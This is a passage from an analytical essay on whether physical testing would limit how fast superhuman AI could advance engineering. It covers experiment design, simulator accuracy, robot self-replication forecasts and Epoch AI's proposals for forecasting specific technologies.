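*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One objection is that such an AI would have to wait for experiments, as humans do. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts the logic of the bottleneck formula. It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times faster overall.

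But the supplement argues that a good enough thinker can also reduce the time physical testing takes. It could find the answer in old data, invent a faster test, run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterward. It could also build equipment that runs experiments faster, or design a device that works whichever answer is right.

Combining tests can save a lot of time. Suppose that engineers want to measure the effects of seven small changes to a wing, and that each drag measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ. Testing the changes one at a time takes eight models, the original and seven variants, and each effect has an error of σ√2, or 1.41σ. Alternatively, the engineers could build eight models with different combinations of changes, arranged so that each change is present on four models and absent from the other four.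 Each effect is then the difference between two averages of four, with an error of

σ√(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71σ.

This is half the error that testing one change at a time would give with the same number of models. To match it that way, the engineers would have to measure every model four times.

The method assumes that the changes do not affect one another. If a bump near the front of the wing moves the shock, it may alter the effect of a change further back. Seven changes have 21 possible pairwise interactions, and eight drag measurements are too few to determine both these and the seven individual effects. A better thinker would have to get the missing information from another source, such as a simulator or the pressure readings from each model. Those readings may contain a lot of information that engineers do not currently use, which would support the supplement's argument.

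Running many rough tests does not remove a bias they all share, and averaging a benchmark over many tasks has the same limit. If wind-tunnel tests of small models all overrate one wing because the Reynolds number is too low, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the error.

Engineers can skip a test by building a design that works for any of its likely results. The supplement gives the example of GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. An aircraft designer could similarly make the flap settings adjustable and choose the best ones after the first flights. For most of a wing's shape, the designer would instead need a larger safety margin, which saves time but usually makes the aircraft worse by adding weight or drag.

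The supplement's historical examples are mixed evidence. Researchers on the Human Genome Project kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years. These improvements shortened the project only from a planned 15 years to 13, a speed-up of 1.15. Later projects benefited far more, because they had the faster methods from the start. AI might likewise speed up the second or third generation of a machine much more than the first.

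Einstein's general relativity is another example. Astronomers did not test the theory on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists did not need to wait. The supplement gives the wait as eight years, which fits a count from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value, and he corrected it in 1915 by improving the theory, without measuring the bending. His correction is an even better example of reasoning replacing a test. But Einstein was looking for an unknown law, whereas aircraft designers already know the laws of airflow and struggle to compute their consequences.

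### Known laws and uncomputable answers

Semiconductor physics illustrates the difference. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. In principle, physicists can calculate it from one equation. But even one sodium atom and one chlorine atom in a salt crystal have 28 electrons between them. If each electron's position can take ten values in each of three dimensions, describing their joint state takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

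Physicists therefore use approximations. With N electrons, the computing time grows as N³ for one common method and as N⁴ for a more accurate one. If the faster method takes 1 minute for 100 electrons, it takes about 17 hours for 1,000. If the more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes nearly two years for 1,000. The faster method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, even a full version of the more accurate method got diamond's band gap wrong by 8%. An AI system might find a better approximation, but nobody knows whether any approximation can be both fast and accurate enough.

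This argument is strongest for a system that has to predict every material or every flow, but a designer can choose cases that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond is uncertain by 5%, a machine that supplies 10% more than the estimate will still break it. Similarly, a wing designer can keep to shapes on which the flow stays attached. Designers who do this give up any better designs whose performance is hard to predict.

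In factories, the simulator may also leave out whatever causes a failure. On one production line, a robot loaded parts into a metal-cutting machine, and a hose sprayed coolant to wash away the chips. At certain hose angles, chips built up in the wrong places over several hours until they interfered with the robot. Even if the hose started in the right position, vibration could move it, or somebody could bump it during an inspection. To predict this failure, a simulator would need to model the chips, the coolant and the people nearby.

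Even with good simulators, an AI system may therefore be unable to verify a machine as easily as a computer program. It could propose a firmer hose mount or a camera to detect chips, and either might work without a perfect simulation. But somebody would first have to suspect that chips were a problem, and the fault appeared only after hours of running.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and warns against generalizing from the success of chess programs. The rules of chess are exact and complete, so a chess program can practise against itself with no sim-to-real gap. A program that designs machines can also practise in simulation, but some of what it learns will reflect the simulator's errors.

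### Robots that build robots

AI could also speed up the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the think tank Forethought, models an economy in which robots build more robots. In the first stage, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work, and their number initially doubles in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

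They expect the doubling to get faster as the robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots has to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. With a first doubling time of one year and three doublings at each rate, ten doublings take

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years,

and multiply the number of robots by about 1,000.

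A thousand times as many robots could build many more wind-tunnel models, test rigs and prototypes. This would shorten the building stage and remove queues for equipment. But tests that have to run for a fixed time, such as a check for wear over thousands of hours, would take just as long.

Somebody also has to design and test the robots. The model's acceleration depends on each generation being cheaper to make than the last, and the industries used to estimate those savings achieved them while building real products. Davidson and Hadshar expect this physical growth to start later and go more slowly than improvements in AI. They add that some technologies may not speed up until physical growth begins, because researchers will lack the facilities for their experiments.

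### One technology at a time

A single forecast for all of engineering would hide very large differences in how long designs take to build and test. In RoboBuilder, people spent less than two hours per robot on building, repairs and tests, so a small team could complete hundreds of design cycles a year. A wind-tunnel model takes months, and an airliner takes years.

Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but rarely about how difficult particular inventions are. It asks researchers to define each technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long the technology would take to develop or what resources it would need. The only public example it could find that combines a detailed engineering design with assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's design of a minimal solar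 power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. Binder found that such a system could double in size within weeks.

Binder's estimate is much shorter than Davidson and Hadshar's year, but it is for a simple solar system, which needs few kinds of parts. Davidson and Hadshar's is for a growing population of robots, which needs motors, chips, sensors and the factories that make them.

To answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests that researchers instead assume a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, the calculation would at least show what is holding them back. In the aircraft example, design takes only 0.03 of the 5.03 years, which suggests that most of the delay would come from building and testing.

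To show that such studies can work, Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and says it aims to show a plausible route more than to predict a date. Tsiolkovsky's calculation fits that aim, but it doesn't help much with estimating the speed of progress, which also requires knowing how long each test takes and how many tests have to wait for earlier results.

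### Can simulators keep up with designs?

Forecasts disagree partly about whether AI will improve simulators faster than new designs raise the accuracy needed. A simulator can become more accurate and still be less useful for choosing between designs. Suppose the real gains among candidate wings have a standard deviation of 4 drag counts, and the simulator's error in the difference between two wings is also 4. By the earlier formula, the expected real share of a simulated gain is 16/(16 + 16), or 50%. Some years later, AI has halved the error to 2 counts, but the easy improvements are gone and the standard deviation of the real gains is only 1 count. The expected real share is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

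The share stays at 50% only if the simulator's error shrinks as fast as the remaining gains. The evidence so far is mixed. AIAA saw no obvious improvement in accuracy between its last two High Lift workshops, but those workshops mostly reflected the progress of human specialists. In RoboBuilder, a language model made the simulator much more useful, but it needed bench tests and films of real robots.

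Blind predictions would help show how far physical testing limits the speed of AI-driven engineering. An AI system could record its predictions for a series of new shapes before anyone tests them, with each shape further from the designs used to correct its simulator. If the predicted differences in performance stayed accurate, testing would become a smaller part of the schedule. If each new family of shapes needed its own corrections, testing would limit the speed of design however fast the AI worked.

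### How many tests can run at once?

With enough equipment, engineers can run independent tests at the same time, but a test that depends on earlier results has to wait for them. If each test takes time t and the longest chain of dependent tests has d tests, the programme takes at least d × t.

Suppose a programme has 24 tests of one month each. With one test rig, they would take 24 months. If the longest chain of tests that must run one after another has six tests, unlimited rigs would cut the total to six months, which is four times faster. To go faster still, the engineers would have to shorten the tests or remove some from the chain.

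Better reasoning can remove some steps. An engineer who is unsure which of two wings will perform better could build a next prototype for each outcome and discard one, which uses more equipment but saves time. This is harder when safety is the reason for waiting. Test pilots approach an aircraft's top speed in stages because the results at one speed help show whether the next is safe, and adding aircraft does not remove those stages.

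A programme with several times the usual number of test rigs and aircraft would show how much parallel testing can speed up development. If it finished several times faster, robot labour could remove much of the bottleneck. Extra robots would help much less if the programme spent most of its time waiting for single results, as the 777X has waited for its engine seal.

### How much old data still holds

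Manufacturers and research agencies have decades of wind-tunnel and flight measurements. How much these can replace new tests depends on how closely the simulator's errors for the old and new designs are related. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and that an old test has shown the error for the old design exactly. The remaining uncertainty about the new design's error is

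σ√(1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is 0.44σ, so one old test removes more than half of it. If ρ is 0.3, the remaining uncertainty is 0.95σ, and the old test removes only about 5%. Data from many old designs can reduce the uncertainty further, but not if all those designs lack the feature that makes the new one different. For example, measurements on wings with turbulent flow are a poor guide to how a laminar wing will perform after manufacture.

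A smarter system might still find more in the old data than people have. It could detect that simulation errors for many aircraft share a cause, such as a fault in a turbulence model, and correct it in the simulator. The correction might then hold for unfamiliar shapes.

Engineers could test now, without building anything, whether old measurements can predict how new designs will perform. They could give an AI system only the measurements made before a certain year and ask it to predict the results of later tests it has never seen, including tests of aircraft with new kinds of wing. If it predicted results for the new wings about as well as for familiar ones, old data could replace many future tests. If it did well only on familiar wings, a design system would need new measurements each time it proposed something unusual.
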